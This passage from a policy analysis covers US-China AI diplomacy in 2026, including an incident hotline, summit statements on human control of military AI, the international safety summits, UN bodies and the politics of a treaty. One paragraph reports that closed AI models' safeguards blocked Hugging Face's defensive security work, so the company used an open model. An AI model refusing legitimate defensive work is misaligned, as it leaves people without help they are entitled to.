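The American government uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the different names mean the same thing. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use that term. But China's list mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but the governments will need more precise language to define an incident.

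On 10 November Bessent described US aims for the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later the exchange due in November had still not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

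These gaps matter because a channel is useful only if the other side answers and the caller has something to report. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. In the first days after the Hugging Face hack, American officials may not have had anything to report.

The channel could still lead to a commitment, as the Cold War hotline did. The two governments could promise to warn each other within, say, 24 hours of learning that an AI system from one country had entered a network in the other. Each could partly check whether the other kept the promise, because the victim would often discover the intrusion eventually and know whether a warning had come, although it could not easily prove when the other government had found out. The promise would require no inspectors and reveal little about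 anyone's models, so it may be the easiest verifiable commitment to make.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) was more cautious, describing this as something the two leaders wanted to work on. Trump gave no details of any rule. He also said that they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term. Given how his administration uses it, it is unclear whether they talked about systems far beyond human ability or about AI in general.

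The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions.

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If a commander approved an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the third version would allow this, but the first would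 seem to forbid it.

By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If China accepts Bessent's description, the two countries have made a commitment of sorts, broader than the one in Lima. But unless they publish an agreed text, each can decide for itself what it promised.

The understanding also does not address the race to build AGI. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition", and that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls had been among Xi's main requests in September.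 Brookings recommends keeping export controls out of the AI talks, which would prevent a dispute over chips from ending them. But it would also prevent the US from offering looser controls, which are probably what China most wants in return for restraint.

### Trump and global rules

Trump's position changed during the autumn, at least in tone. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). By then his Treasury secretary had proposed the incident channel. By November Trump was talking about guardrails shared with China.

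These positions may be consistent if Trump objects to international bodies more than to deals between leaders. He would be free to interpret or abandon an arrangement with Xi, while a UN agency might issue findings he could not control. If so, proposals that rely on a new international organisation face more resistance in Washington than those the two governments could run themselves.

Developers have asked for more than Trump has offered. On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with promises that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building a global alert system and ways to verify the promises. Altman wanted fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

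Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, warned the council that the greater danger is a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his company tried to use closed American models to defend itself in July, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model. Delangue has a commercial interest because Hugging Face's business is sharing open models. But the company's experience is still a problem for any agreement that would restrict such models.

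### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no obligations, but both rivals endorsed the same description of the danger.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including the leading American developers and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework, but it was much harder to check whether the company had stayed below its thresholds. Nothing stopped a company from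 changing its thresholds or weakening its pledge to pause, and several American companies later weakened theirs.

Later summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to. In New Delhi a year later, the United States joined China and more than 80 other signatories in a voluntary declaration that focused on spreading AI's benefits. This does not show that the United States would sign an agreement to limit AI. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that the Trump administration would "totally reject global governance of AI".

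The summits' most useful products may be technical. Governments at the Bletchley meeting commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio assess what AI can do and what could go wrong. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, which could narrow the disagreements about risk that make restraint harder. It makes no policy recommendations, and governments can ignore it.

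The AI institutes of several countries also formed a network in November 2024, with Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union among its members. The United States hosted its first meeting. The institutes have tested models together to compare their methods. An agreement would need such comparisons for one country to trust another's results. The network has helped allies agree on how to test models, but it has done little to help the United States and China agree, because China is not a member.

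### The UN and China's alternative

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research, and the dialogue gives every member state a place to discuss it. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can order a country to do anything. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against.

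The UN's broad membership gives smaller countries a voice they would lack in an agreement run by the United States and China, but it also makes strong rules harder to agree on. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, warns that the UN's search for consensus can reduce a text to whatever the most reluctant member will accept, and that the UN lacks the speed and technical ability to keep up with AI.

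China proposed another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Many governments have reason to share this worry, since both MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would leave most of them dependent on others for frontier AI.

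The United States leads its own coalition, Pax Silica, which Chatham House describes as cooperation on supply chains and economic advantage. Rival coalitions could make it easier for each great power to bring its partners into an agreement later. For now, they compete for members, and neither includes the rival power.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Multilateral talks on autonomous weapons are closer to producing rules. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to draw up a text, and governments have yet to decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia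 has also resisted binding rules.

Any text would cover how armies use AI, and probably not how fast companies make it more capable. Its timetable is still a bad sign for a treaty on AGI. If Amodei is right to fear a far more damaging incident within a year, even two years of drafting would be too long.

### Whether an agreement is politically possible

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower development, although the results depend heavily on the question. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed, but neither option mentioned China.

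In a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters worried about China could choose it too.

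Also in 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland asked voters more directly about an international arrangement. After considering arguments for and against, about three-quarters supported an international agency able to inspect large AI projects. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but it doesn't show that the same people would welcome Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or still support the agency after months of advertisements against it.

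Even with public support, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections does not let them approve one alone. Only the president can negotiate a treaty. A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead, but the next president can drop it.

Chatham House judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both the United States and China at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its industry through an agreement when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. It expects serious international rules, if any come at all, to follow a crisis that makes inaction worse than cooperation.

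The judgement fits the record, but both reasons are weaker than they look. American law can slow OpenAI but not Alibaba, so an international agreement offers Washington something that domestic regulation cannot. China's objection is strong against inspecting what a data centre is computing, but weaker against counting chips or timing their replies. Those checks need no access to a model, although a government may not want to reveal that information either. Chatham House's point that governments disagree about the evidence is stronger, because a government that considers the danger small has little reason to make sacrifices to reduce it.

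The opposing argument is that fear has already pushed both governments to negotiate. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that senior officials in both countries became more worried after Anthropic released Mythos in April. In May, the two governments agreed to hold talks, and two months after the Hugging Face hack they agreed on an incident channel. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risk. In China, a paper from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, warns that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, the same misunderstanding Bessent wants to prevent.

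The timing fits this explanation, but Biden and Xi had agreed to talks in 2023, before either incident, and governments have other reasons to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official quoted by Chow, values dialogue because it helps the United States see where China is going and where it is vulnerable. A government could want that information while racing as hard as it can. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators attributed the September talks to Washington's fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

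So far, fear has produced measures that don't require either side to give up much. A phone line doesn't reduce anyone's supply of chips, and the United States tightened its chip controls in the same week that its president praised cooperation. Agreeing on a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one would be better evidence that the two governments are prepared to make concessions. They could start on this when Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two leaders will also have to deal with tariffs, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).
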